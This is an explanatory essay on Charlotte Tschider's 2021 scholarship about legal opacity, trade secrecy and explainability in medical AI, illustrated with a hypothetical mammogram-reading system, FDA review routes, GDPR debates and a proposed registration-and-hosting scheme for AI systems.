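# Charlotte Tschider on opacity, explainability and trade secrecy in medical AI law

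## The black-box problem in medicine before 2021

Charlotte Tschider is a law professor at Loyola University Chicago who writes on artificial intelligence, data protection, privacy, cybersecurity and medical devices. Tschider joined the law school in 2020 after a career outside universities, according to Loyola University Chicago's profile *Charlotte Tschider*. A biography from about that time on the scholarly hosting site bepress lists nearly two decades of management and consulting work in information technology, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. The employers were the retailer Target, Carlson Wagonlit Travel and, most recently, the device maker Medtronic. Tschider's scholarship reflects this background, with many pages on how companies build, host and protect their systems.

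A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose way of getting from one to the other is hidden. By 2020, legal scholars had argued for more than a decade about what to do with such systems. Most of them wanted transparency, meaning that information about a system should reach the people who use it, regulate it or are affected by its results. Many specifically wanted explainability, meaning that someone could explain, in terms a person can follow, how an algorithm reached a given output. Tschider responded to this debate in two 2021 papers, *Legal Opacity* and *Beyond the "Black Box"*, arguing that the law itself makes medical AI harder to examine and that a duty to explain the algorithm is a poor remedy.

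### A hospital licenses a mammogram reader

Suppose a community hospital licenses an AI system that reads mammograms. The radiology department sends each image to the vendor's software, which may well run on a server the hospital does not own. The software returns a score for the likelihood of cancer and may mark a suspicious spot. A radiologist reviews the image and the score and decides whether to call the patient back. One day the score is low and the radiologist agrees, but a year later the patient has a tumor that was visible on the original image. The patient, the hospital and the regulator would all want to know what went wrong.

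Software of this kind is usually a neural network. The vendor collected many old mammograms, each labelled with whether the patient turned out to have cancer, and the network learned from them how to match images to labels. Nobody wrote a rule such as "a mass with a spiky edge raises the score". Computer scientists call this supervised learning. Edwards and Veale describe its aim in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) as predicting the correct label (the "ground truth") when only the input is available.

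The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel. Each unit, or "neuron", in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, so that its output is

*f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. These outputs feed the next layer, and so on to the last, which yields a single score between 0 and 1. At the start the weights are random and the score is worthless. Training consists in comparing the score with the label, working out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have brought the two closer, and nudging all the weights accordingly. After many passes through the collection the network tells the two sorts of image apart rather well. The most complex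 networks, Tschider notes, can have more than 1,000 layers.

After training, the vendor owns a file of weights, often millions of them, with no record of reasons for the scores they produce. Each weight affects the score of every image, and its effect depends on all the other weights. The most careful account of this difficulty in the legal literature is Selbst and Barocas's *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), which calls a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous and interdependent that a person cannot practically inspect them. It borrows a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which is whether someone could run the model in their head. That is easier when the output changes at a steady rate with the input (linearity), always in the same direction (monotonicity) and without sudden jumps (continuity), and when there are few variables (low dimensionality).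 A formula that added points for age and for the size of a lump would pass easily. The mammogram network takes in millions of pixels, and brightening one of them may raise the score for one patient and lower it for another.

A further problem, which Selbst and Barocas mention in a footnote, is that a network that works on images can learn features that match no human concept, so even a patient reader would have no words for what it detects. They considered this less pressing for their purposes because the models that decide on credit and similar opportunities mostly use variables that experts chose by hand, such as length of employment. In medical imaging, however, the problem is common. Much of the debate developed around credit scores and welfare benefits, so some of the remedies it produced work poorly in radiology.

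The mammogram reader's vendor still knows which hospitals supplied the images, who labeled them and how the software performed in testing. A hospital might learn more from those facts than from the model's weights. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, warned in 2019 that a system trained at well-resourced hospitals may work less well at poorer ones. A community hospital would want to check for this problem, but its ability to do so depends largely on law.

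### Trade secrets, patents and FDA review

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence for as long as it stays secret, which may be forever, but not against a competitor who works it out independently or by taking a product apart. The vendor can show its training data to an engineer or a customer who has promised confidentiality, but it loses the protection once the details are public. An order to explain the mammogram reader to every patient could therefore deprive the vendor of a valuable asset, depending on how much the explanation revealed.

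Price (2015), in *Black-Box Medicine*, shows how much such a secret can be worth with the case of Myriad Genetics, a company that tests for mutations in the BRCA genes linked to breast cancer. While its patents kept rivals out, Myriad built a database connecting gene variants to disease. Only about 3% of its samples contained a variant it could not interpret, compared with 20% to 30% for competitors. The Supreme Court ruled against its patents on isolated DNA in 2013, but Myriad still had the database, and its better results brought in more samples, which enlarged the database further. Keeping such data secret is sound business for a single firm, but it leaves medical data scattered, which Price points out is unusually harmful in a field that works by finding faint patterns in very large collections.

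A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it. In return, the inventor may exclude others for twenty years from the date of the application, after which anyone may use it. Patents suit the mammogram reader poorly, for two reasons that Price sets out. First, the vendor may be unable to describe how the network does what it does. Second, the Supreme Court has narrowed what a patent can cover. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), it refused a patent on a method for converting numbers into binary form because the method was an abstract idea. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), it treated a way of adjusting drug doses to blood levels as a law of nature. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), it held that adding an ordinary computer does not make an abstract idea patentable. The description problem may be the smaller of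 the two. Price (2015), a separate short article on that requirement, judged it a major hurdle for black-box medicine but not an insurmountable one. Still, secrecy is the easy choice for a vendor, because it is free and may last indefinitely, while a patent is uncertain and requires publication.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the medical devices that vendors sell to hospitals, sorting them into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class go on sale without prior review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a "510(k)" notification, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent can use a route called De Novo. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, normally including clinical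 studies, that the device is reasonably safe and effective. Mammogram software has reached the market by more than one of these routes.

On any review pathway, the FDA must decide whether the device is safe and does its job. The vendor can show this with test results, such as how many known cancers the software caught, how many false alarms it raised, and how radiologists performed with and without it. The FDA can clear a device on such evidence without an explanation of any individual score. It must also keep trade secrets in the file confidential, so hospitals do not automatically learn what its reviewers learn. According to Tschider, as late as 2021 the agency was reviewing AI devices without having issued mandatory requirements or comprehensive guidance written for AI.

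### The debate over transparency

The demand for transparency began with government computers. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland, studied the systems that American agencies used to cut off Medicaid and food stamps or to keep people off airplanes. Programmers had changed the rules while turning them into code, often without noticing. Colorado's benefits system asked applicants for food stamps whether they were beggars, and it seems to have imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients. Citron wanted the law to require an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each automated decision, and to make hearing officers explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. She also wanted vendors to publish their source code, agencies to test the software on invented cases before launch and after every change of policy, and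 the public to have some part in the design. These proposals were demanding but workable for the systems she studied, because people had written the rules and an audit trail could print them.

In a 2011 article and then in *The Black Box Society* (2015), Frank Pasquale criticized finance and internet firms for hiding their scoring methods behind trade secrecy, and compared the public to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on the wall. Pasquale wanted the law to favor transparency over secrecy where the stakes for individuals were high enough, but acknowledged that people might game a system if they could see how it worked. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued more specifically that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge scores that harm them.

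Price brought the subject to medicine and shifted its focus away from deliberate secrecy. Price defines black-box medicine as the use of opaque computational models to make decisions about health care, and adds that these models are opaque "to everyone", including their makers. Unlike the firms Pasquale described, which hid information they could have disclosed, a vendor of mammogram software may have no explanation to disclose. Price therefore asked for proof that the algorithms work more than for explanations of them. The proposals included new incentives to assemble data and validate algorithms, and an FDA that would either certify algorithms itself or certify outside bodies to check them. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price 2017) also called for disclosure, so that hospitals, other providers and insurers could share the work of evaluation with the FDA.

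In Europe, the debate was about what the law already required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, as Babic and Cohen (2024) recount, read this as creating a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right exists. One of their objections was that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles then defended the right as a fair reading of the binding articles.

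Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, who works on technology policy, doubted that the right to an explanation was worth fighting for. Several of the gaps they identified apply to the mammogram case. A radiologist makes the final call, so the decision is probably not "solely" automated. The vendor can invoke trade secret protection, and the patient may not know that software was involved. Algorithms also tend to harm groups, while data protection gives rights to individuals, who seldom have the time or knowledge to use them. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy" and wanted the law to rely on other parts of the GDPR, such as compulsory impact assessments and certification schemes, and to let regulators and civil society groups examine a system as a whole. They took the same view a year later in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), where they kept a place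 for individual rights but thought that impact assessments, judicial review and repositories of models deserved more attention.

Selbst and Barocas call a model nonintuitive when people can state the relationship it relies on but cannot make sense of why it should hold. Suppose someone extracted a rule from the mammogram network that a certain texture in the healthy breast raises the score for the other one. The radiologist would know the rule but still could not tell whether it reflects biology or a quirk of one manufacturer's scanner. They argued that laws and technical tools had aimed almost entirely at inscrutability, and that fixing it does not solve this separate problem. They wanted the law to require developers to document how they built a model and why they made their choices, and to give the people who must judge the model access to that record.

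By the spring of 2020, writers in the field could be sorted by the kind of opacity they had in mind. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman 2020) distinguishes three kinds. The first is secrecy. The maker of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, kept its method as a trade secret even from Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whose judge cited its score in sentencing him to six years in prison. A court can end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure. The second is complexity, for which a court can call an expert. The third is inherent in some deep learning systems. For those, Chesterman thought the law might need new forms of explanation, might have to accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or might have to keep machines away from certain decisions altogether.

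Chesterman and Price had recognized that nobody might be able to comply with an order to explain an algorithm, and Citron's test cases would work just as well on a program that no one understood. Much of the rest of the proposals assumed that someone could explain the algorithm if required to. An audit trail needs rules it can record, and a patient who wants to contest a low score needs someone at the vendor who can say what produced it. Tschider identified this assumption in the due process proposals of Citron and of Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who had extended the idea to big data. Many of the proposals treated the algorithm's opacity as secrecy imposed by its owner, which a strong enough law could remove.

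## 2021: how law adds to the technical opacity of medical AI

### Explanations that expire

In *Beyond the "Black Box"*, Tschider argues that an order to explain a modern algorithm can fail for two reasons, which she combines in the term "dynamic inscrutability". The algorithm is inscrutable because it is too complex for even its developers to explain, and dynamic because it keeps learning from new data, so any explanation would be out of date after the next change. Tschider introduced the term to distinguish such systems from algorithms that are opaque only because a company has decided not to share them.

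Tschider traces the complexity to the layers between a network's input and output, and calls them "hidden and intentionally obscured", which is a little misleading. Engineers call them hidden only because they are neither the input nor the output, and the vendor of the mammogram reader could print every number in them. Tschider's conclusion still holds, because the printout would contain no reasons. Engineers are building tools to explain single decisions, but Tschider doubts that their output will help much with the most complex systems.

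If the mammogram reader retrained itself every night on the day's images, a patient who came back a year later with a tumor would be asking about a version that the vendor had since replaced hundreds of times. To answer, the vendor would need a stored copy of the algorithm for every decision, which Tschider considers possible but highly inefficient. She concedes in a footnote that a developer can "lock" a model, meaning that it stops learning before release, but adds that this is "not the typical or most accurate state for AI".

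In the United States, however, medical devices are typically locked. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a maker generally has to file again to change it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) also describes AI devices on the market as generally locked.

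The main exception is the predetermined change control plan. The maker files it with the original application, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It may then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress authorized them in 2022, and the agency's current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025. Even an approved plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The makers of Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, updated their product under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data was not used to train it.

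Few makers have such a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found approved plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, 16.7%, in a sample of 168 devices from 2024. By either count, the great majority of makers must go back to the FDA before making a significant change.

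So the "dynamic" part of dynamic inscrutability mostly does not apply to the mammogram reader. The version that scored the patient's image was a fixed file, and an expert could rerun the image through it if the vendor had kept it. This was also true in 2021, but Tschider was writing about AI in general, including self-driving cars and hiring software. Hospitals also use programs that fall outside the FDA's definition of a device and can change freely.

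Tschider may still be right that locking reduces accuracy, since a locked model cannot adjust when a hospital's patients or scanners change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes the same trade-off in Europe, where the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a static model. Locking also leaves a network "inscrutable," as hard to explain as one that is still learning, although a locked network does not change while people test it.

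### Price and Rai on secrecy

*Legal Opacity*, Tschider's other 2021 paper, responds to *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* (2021), an essay by Price and Arti Rai, a law professor at Duke. Price and Rai take a more hopeful view of black boxes than is usual in the legal literature. They distinguish the opacity of the tool, meaning the machine learning model, from the opacity of the system that scientists use it to study, such as the human body. They argue that an opaque tool can make an opaque system clearer, provided that developers do not keep the tool secret.

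Price and Rai illustrate this with a model that predicts how patients will respond to a drug, partly from what they eat for breakfast. The link might be a fluke, or it might reflect income, if better-off people both eat differently and take their pills more regularly. It might also be due to grapefruit, which contains chemicals that interfere with an enzyme involved in processing drugs. A scientist who sees only the prediction cannot tell which explanation is right. With the training data and an account of how the model was trained, the scientist could rule out some explanations and test the rest. They also cite work by Ziad Obermeyer, in which a model used X-rays to predict patients' knee pain considerably better than radiologists did. This suggested that non-white patients had real knee damage that standard readings miss.

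Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, so one could argue that only performance matters for medical AI too. Price and Rai agree that performance comes first, but point out that knowing which inputs drive a model helps to predict whether it will work on a different population, such as a community hospital's.

Price and Rai say that complexity, non-intuitiveness and secrecy all make a tool opaque, but that only secrecy results entirely from a developer's choice, so they think it is the easiest for policy to change. The training data is usually the secret worth keeping, since large firms give away versions of their learning code. Price and Rai do not want to attack trade secret law directly, because developers who lost its protection might simply hide their work more thoroughly. They prefer public funding for large datasets, better disclosure in patents, pressure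 from insurers, and easier market access from the FDA in return for disclosure.

### Three legal sources of opacity

In *Legal Opacity*, Tschider (2021) argues that scholars have paid too little attention to how law adds to the opacity of medical AI. Tschider uses "legal opacity" to mean opacity that results from companies' legal choices, many of them discretionary, together with regulatory barriers. Its three sources are trade secrecy, contract terms on confidentiality and data ownership, and privacy law. Each makes AI more opaque on its own, and their effects add up. Tschider argues that, combined with technical opacity, they form "a nearly insurmountable barrier" to transparency.

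The regulatory barriers are the most important addition to Price and Rai's account. They treated secrecy as the developer's choice and, to keep their analysis manageable, assumed that disclosure could be made safe for the people whose data trained the model. If privacy law is itself a source of opacity, that assumption leaves out part of the problem, because a vendor who wanted to publish everything might not be allowed to.

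For the mammogram reader, trade secrecy covers the network's weights, the vendor's training records and the labeled images. The vendor can keep all of these from rivals, outside researchers and patients, and can decide how much to show the hospital.

Contracts can restrict information that is not a trade secret. A vendor's license might forbid a hospital to publish its own figures on missed cancers, or to let a university team run test images through the software. Such a clause would keep useful facts from other hospitals considering the same purchase. The vendor may itself be barred from sharing the training images, if the hospitals that supplied them kept ownership and prohibited further sharing.

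Privacy law protects those images because they come from patients' records. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, lets hospitals share identifiable records for treatment, but for many other purposes it requires the patient's permission or the removal of identifying details. A researcher who wanted to check whether the training set included enough women from poorer areas might therefore get no access, or get a version without the relevant details. Even with names removed, someone may be able to trace health data back to a person.

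Removing one legal source of opacity would leave the others in place. If Congress abolished trade secrets in medical algorithms, the license would still bar the hospital from publishing its error figures, privacy law would still restrict sharing of the training images, and the vendor could still keep the weights on its own server. If a state instead voided the confidentiality clauses, the hospital could publish those figures but not the weights or training images, which it never had. Looser privacy rules would let the vendor share the images but give it no reason to.

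Even so, "nearly insurmountable" overstates the barrier for some purposes. Another hospital that only wants to know how many cancers the software missed doesn't need the weights or the training images, so the confidentiality clause may be its only obstacle. The barrier is highest for someone who wants to reconstruct how the vendor built the system.

Tschider wants to limit legal opacity rather than abolish it. The limits would depend on the sector and the purpose of transparency, since some AI can change the course of a life and some is merely convenient. The law might limit legal opacity in three situations: where the individual or patient benefits, where incentives can bring about data sharing and disclosure of the technology, or "in a protected state" where transparency and explanation are necessary. The quoted phrase seems to mean disclosure under some guarantee of confidentiality.

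Buccafusco et al. (2025) reach a similar view of trade secrets in general, and consider "piecemeal, contextualized limits" the most workable approach for the foreseeable future. But Tschider's first condition is very broad. Almost any disclosure about a cancer detector might benefit some patient, so a regulator would still have to decide how much benefit justifies how much loss to the vendor. The second condition is easier to apply, and Price and Rai's proposals on funding and insurers would fit it well.

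### Natural trade secrets and patents

A company normally has to make an effort to keep a trade secret, but Tschider argues in *Beyond the "Black Box"* that some algorithms stay secret without that effort. If the maker cannot say how a network reaches its results, a competitor will not find out by taking the product apart. Tschider calls such an algorithm a natural trade secret, and expects that companies with no incentive to disclose these secrets will turn them into legally enforceable ones.

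This helps to explain why secrecy appeals to vendors, but it blurs the difference between understanding a network and having a copy of it. Someone who stole the mammogram reader's weights could use them the same day without understanding them. The vendor therefore still has to protect the weights with passwords and confidentiality agreements, like any other trade secret.

A rival may be able to copy a model without having its file. Price and Rai describe an experiment on an online machine learning service that returned a confidence value with each answer. Researchers trained their own model on a few thousand pairs of questions and answers from the service and produced a near-copy. Commentators doubted that this would work on more complex models, and the mammogram reader is complex. But it also returns a score with each answer, and a large hospital has plenty of images to send it.

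Tschider expects the Supreme Court's rule against patenting abstract ideas to exclude machine-produced formulas, so patents do little to protect the algorithm itself. Copyright is also weak, because it protects the expression of an idea but lets others use the processes and methods. A company may, however, be able to patent the process it used to create the algorithm, or the architecture of the system around it. Tschider cites a World Intellectual Property Organization report of a steep rise in AI patenting since 2013, so many companies clearly think patents are worth having.

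Even where a patent is available, outsiders may learn little from it. Tschider notes that software patents need not include source code. She adds that applicants often claim as much as they can while keeping the details as trade secrets, which can give them both exclusive rights and secrecy. Price and Rai agree that patent law's disclosure requirement is largely ineffective.

With patents so uncertain, Tschider expects companies to resist any duty to explain an algorithm's decisions, because doing so would probably end its trade secret status, "depending on the extent of the required disclosure". That qualification matters because an order to explain a network cannot reveal its workings if nobody can explain them, and a network that somebody can explain was never a natural trade secret. Disclosure therefore threatens secrecy most for simpler models, and for facts about the training data and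 design choices, which the vendor's staff fully understand. By Tschider's own account, those facts also matter most for safety.

### How much secrecy an explanation costs

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled on the conflict between trade secrets and the right to an explanation, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not follow it. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's in that particular case. National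 law may not impose a general rule that excludes the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling weakens Tschider's argument that forced explanation destroys secrecy. Under the ruling, a company can explain a decision in plain terms while keeping the formula confidential, and any dispute over the rest goes to an official rather than the public. This comes close to disclosure "in a protected state". The ruling helps less with a deep network, since it depends on somebody being able to state the principles behind a decision. The mammogram patient might not be able to rely on it anyway, because a radiologist makes the final decision.

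Another defense of secrecy is that people who know how an algorithm works will game it. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg conclude that this defense justifies secrecy in far fewer cases than companies and governments assume. Gaming does harm only if people can change the features the algorithm relies on and the change leads to a wrong decision. Patients cannot change the tissue in a mammogram the way job applicants can add keywords to a résumé.

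Price and Rai mention that a dishonest clinic might alter an image to obtain a better-paid diagnosis, but add that it could presumably commit the same fraud by simpler means. In radiology, then, the vendor's main remaining argument for secrecy is that it paid for the training data and does not want rivals to get them for free. That is a much stronger reason to protect the dataset than to withhold test results.

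### What device makers publish

Test results are still often missing from the public record. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in 2025, reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices. Of these summaries, 46.7% did not give a study design and 53.3% did not give a sample size. Only 31 (4.5%) described the participants' demographics, and in 13 of those, members of racial or ethnic minorities made up less than a fifth of participants. Among the devices whose summaries named a study design, only six had been tested in a randomized trial. No testing or validation data were available online for 88.6% of the devices.

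The FDA may have seen information in the confidential file that is missing from a summary. Hospitals and patients cannot see that file, however, and Tschider's three sources do not easily explain the omissions. The number of women in a study, for example, is of little use to a competitor and does not identify any of them. The maker more likely left it out because nobody required it.

Reporting may be improving slowly. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of the summaries in the sample of 168 devices from 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A hospital would want both figures before licensing a mammogram reader, and a vendor could publish them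 without explaining any individual score.

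## 2021: disclosure and testing instead of explanation

### The choices around the algorithm

The constructive half of *Beyond the "Black Box"* considers what else a vendor could disclose, or let others test, even if nobody could explain its network. Tschider argues that the safety and fairness of an AI system depend largely on choices people make: which data to collect, how to train and correct the model, what goal to set for it, and what servers and networks to run it on. An explanation of the finished algorithm would leave out most of these choices.

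The vendor of the mammogram reader, for example, chose the hospitals that supplied the images. It also decided whether a clear-looking scan should count as "cancer" in training if the woman developed a tumor eighteen months later, and how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found. If hospitals send images to a distant server, a security failure there could corrupt them. Tschider considers such tampering especially dangerous in a system nobody can explain, because people are less likely to notice it. She adds that a model built for mammograms may do badly on ultrasound images, and that nobody writing general technical standards can anticipate every such use.

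Yoo (2024) comes to much the same view in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*. Yoo wants developers to disclose the source, scope and quality of their training data and the tests they ran before release, and to keep evaluating a system afterwards. Reading the code alone can mislead, because a race variable that looks like proof of discrimination may have been included to correct for biased training data.

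But reading a model can also expose a fault in the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a well-known case. A model trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die learned the rule that asthma lowered the risk. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent such patients home. The fault came from the data, as Tschider would expect, but the researchers found it because they could read the rule.

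Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wants developers to use models that a person can follow from the start. An explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model of the original, and it must sometimes be wrong, because otherwise it could replace the original. Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests, a simple model often predicts as well as a complex one. If so, inscrutability is often a choice developers make, and Tschider accepts it too readily.

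Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Even so, Rudin's group has built a readable network for mammograms, which Barnett and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography*. The network compares the edge of a lump with the edges of lumps it saw in training and shows the doctor the resemblance. It classified those edges as accurately as a black box trained on the same data. Classifying edges is a narrower job than searching a whole image for cancer, so the result doesn't prove that a readable model could replace the hospital's product. A readable model trained only at wealthy hospitals could still fail elsewhere, so Tschider's point about data still holds. But a regulator could reasonably ask a vendor whether it had tried a readable model first.

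### Whether explanations help clinicians

Tschider accepts that doctors might benefit from knowing how a diagnostic algorithm works, because they could check whether it used all the relevant factors. Explanations may help developers too. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends looking at which features matter most across all of a model's predictions, since relying very heavily on race or age could be a sign of bias.

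*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind the prediction. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, one of which favored pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Although the explanations for the biased models often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, seeing them made a difference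 of only about two points, which could be due to chance.

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is sound. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose an insulin dose three times: alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, then with an explanation as well. In 10 cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers replaced the explanation with a false one, made by shuffling how much each factor had supposedly contributed to the dose. A law that required explanations would need checks like this one, because a false explanation could lead a doctor to reject a correct dose.

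Language models complicate the problem by explaining their answers in fluent prose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that earlier studies mostly measured whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations affected doctors. Jabbour's results support Tschider's doubts about explanation as a safeguard at the bedside. They apply less to developers and inspectors, who have more time and can examine thousands of cases together.

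### The registration and hosting proposal

Instead of a duty to explain, Tschider proposes that Congress create a patent-like right for AI systems. The vendor of the mammogram reader would apply to the US Patent and Trademark Office for exclusive rights for a limited term. The term would be shorter than a patent's usual twenty years, because AI improves so quickly that a system that old would have little value to the public. Tschider leaves the exact length to studies of different industries. The vendor could no longer claim trade secrecy for anything it disclosed, such as its training process. It could keep the algorithm itself secret, although Tschider thinks a very complex one needs little protection.

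The vendor would have to describe the whole system in one application rather than patent its parts separately. It would state the algorithm's purpose, the planned use of the system, the likely risks and benefits, and how it built the system. The last item resembles the documentation Selbst and Barocas wanted. Tschider compares the result to a product label.

The patent office would also post a link to a working version of the algorithm. The office would use it to confirm that the invention worked, and competitors, agencies, advocacy groups and other experts could test it for faults. Their findings and ratings could appear on the same page, and an agency such as the FDA could require the vendor to respond. The vendor would have to maintain the link for as long as the algorithm existed, even after the exclusive rights had ended. It would also have to save a copy whenever the algorithm changed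 materially, and at least once a month. If the system proved unsafe or unfair, the government could revoke the exclusive rights until the vendor fixed it and it passed a new test.

The archive would preserve every version of a locked device that had scored a patient. If a model retrained every night, monthly copies would preserve only about one version in thirty, unless each night's change counted as material. The archive might then lack the version that analyzed the patient's image in the mammogram case.

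Revocation is an odd penalty for an unsafe product, because the vendor would lose its monopoly but could go on selling, and its rivals could build the same faulty system. Only the FDA, or another regulator with power over sales, could take the software out of hospitals.

A vendor might also prefer to keep its secrets, since registration would give it only a short monopoly and would let competitors post its mistakes on a public page. Tschider expects the scheme to appeal to start-ups, because investors may consider a registered right more secure than a secret. It would appeal less to an established firm with a large private collection of images, which has the most to disclose. However, Tschider suggests that Congress could make hosting compulsory for uses likely to harm people.

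Compulsory disclosure raises a constitutional problem, because the government must pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of data it had submitted to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that disclosing data submitted under a promise of confidentiality could be a taking. The company had no such claim for data it submitted knowing that the agency might disclose them. Tschider relies on this limit, since a vendor would register voluntarily, on known terms and in return for exclusive rights. Yoo cites the case for the protection it gives trade secrets, and warns that the government may have to compensate owners when it passes their algorithms on. The two readings are compatible, since a scheme for future registrations would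 be fairly safe, while an order to publish files that the FDA already holds in confidence would be much riskier.

Tschider's precedent for the new right is the Plant Patent Act of 1930. Before then, plant breeders could not obtain enforceable patents, because the law treated plants as products of nature and breeders could not describe a new variety precisely enough. Congress made new varieties patentable if the breeder could reproduce them asexually, for example from cuttings, and relaxed the requirement for a written description. The act shows that Congress can design a special right for inventions that fit ordinary patent law badly. It is a weaker precedent for disclosure, because Congress required less description from breeders than from other inventors. Tschider would require more from AI vendors, and the hosted version would have to make up for whatever no one can describe in words.

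The article also draws on Yale law professor Jack Balkin's idea of the "information fiduciary", a company that owes special duties to people who depend on it and cannot see what it does. Balkin would add duties to the wider public. Tschider finds these ideas useful as a guide to what companies should disclose, but writes in a footnote that she does not necessarily support making the role a legal one. Her scheme depends on an exchange of benefits, so courts would not have to decide how much loyalty a software company owes a patient.

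Tschider would still require explanations in limited cases, especially where a government uses AI to decide who receives public support or how long someone spends in prison. Officials might then have to put the explanation in terms a non-expert could follow, and the hosted version would supplement it. Ashley Deeks argues more broadly, in a Columbia Law Review essay, that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic outcomes, and notes that such algorithms come up in criminal, administrative and civil cases. The civil cases could include the mammogram patient's lawsuit, which is not among Tschider's examples.

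### Testing the mammogram reader from outside

The hosted version would allow black-box testing, in which testers feed a system inputs and examine its outputs without looking inside. In an invented example, an advocacy group collects and submits mammograms from women with confirmed breast cancer, 200 from each of two patient groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the test | 200 | 200 |
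| Detected by the software | 184 | 160 |
| Missed | 16 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 80% |

Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, is 184/200 for Group A and 160/200 for Group B. The software misses two and a half times as many cancers in Group B. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.067,

or roughly 5 to 19 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hospital that mostly treats women from Group B could turn the product down, or have a second radiologist read the images with low scores.

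The test does not reveal the cause. Women in Group B may have denser breast tissue or smaller tumors, their hospitals may use older scanners, or the vendor may have trained the network on too few women from that group. The testers could rule out some of these causes by comparing tumors of similar size, or by altering images to imitate another scanner and seeing whether the scores change. They would need the vendor's written disclosure to check the training data.

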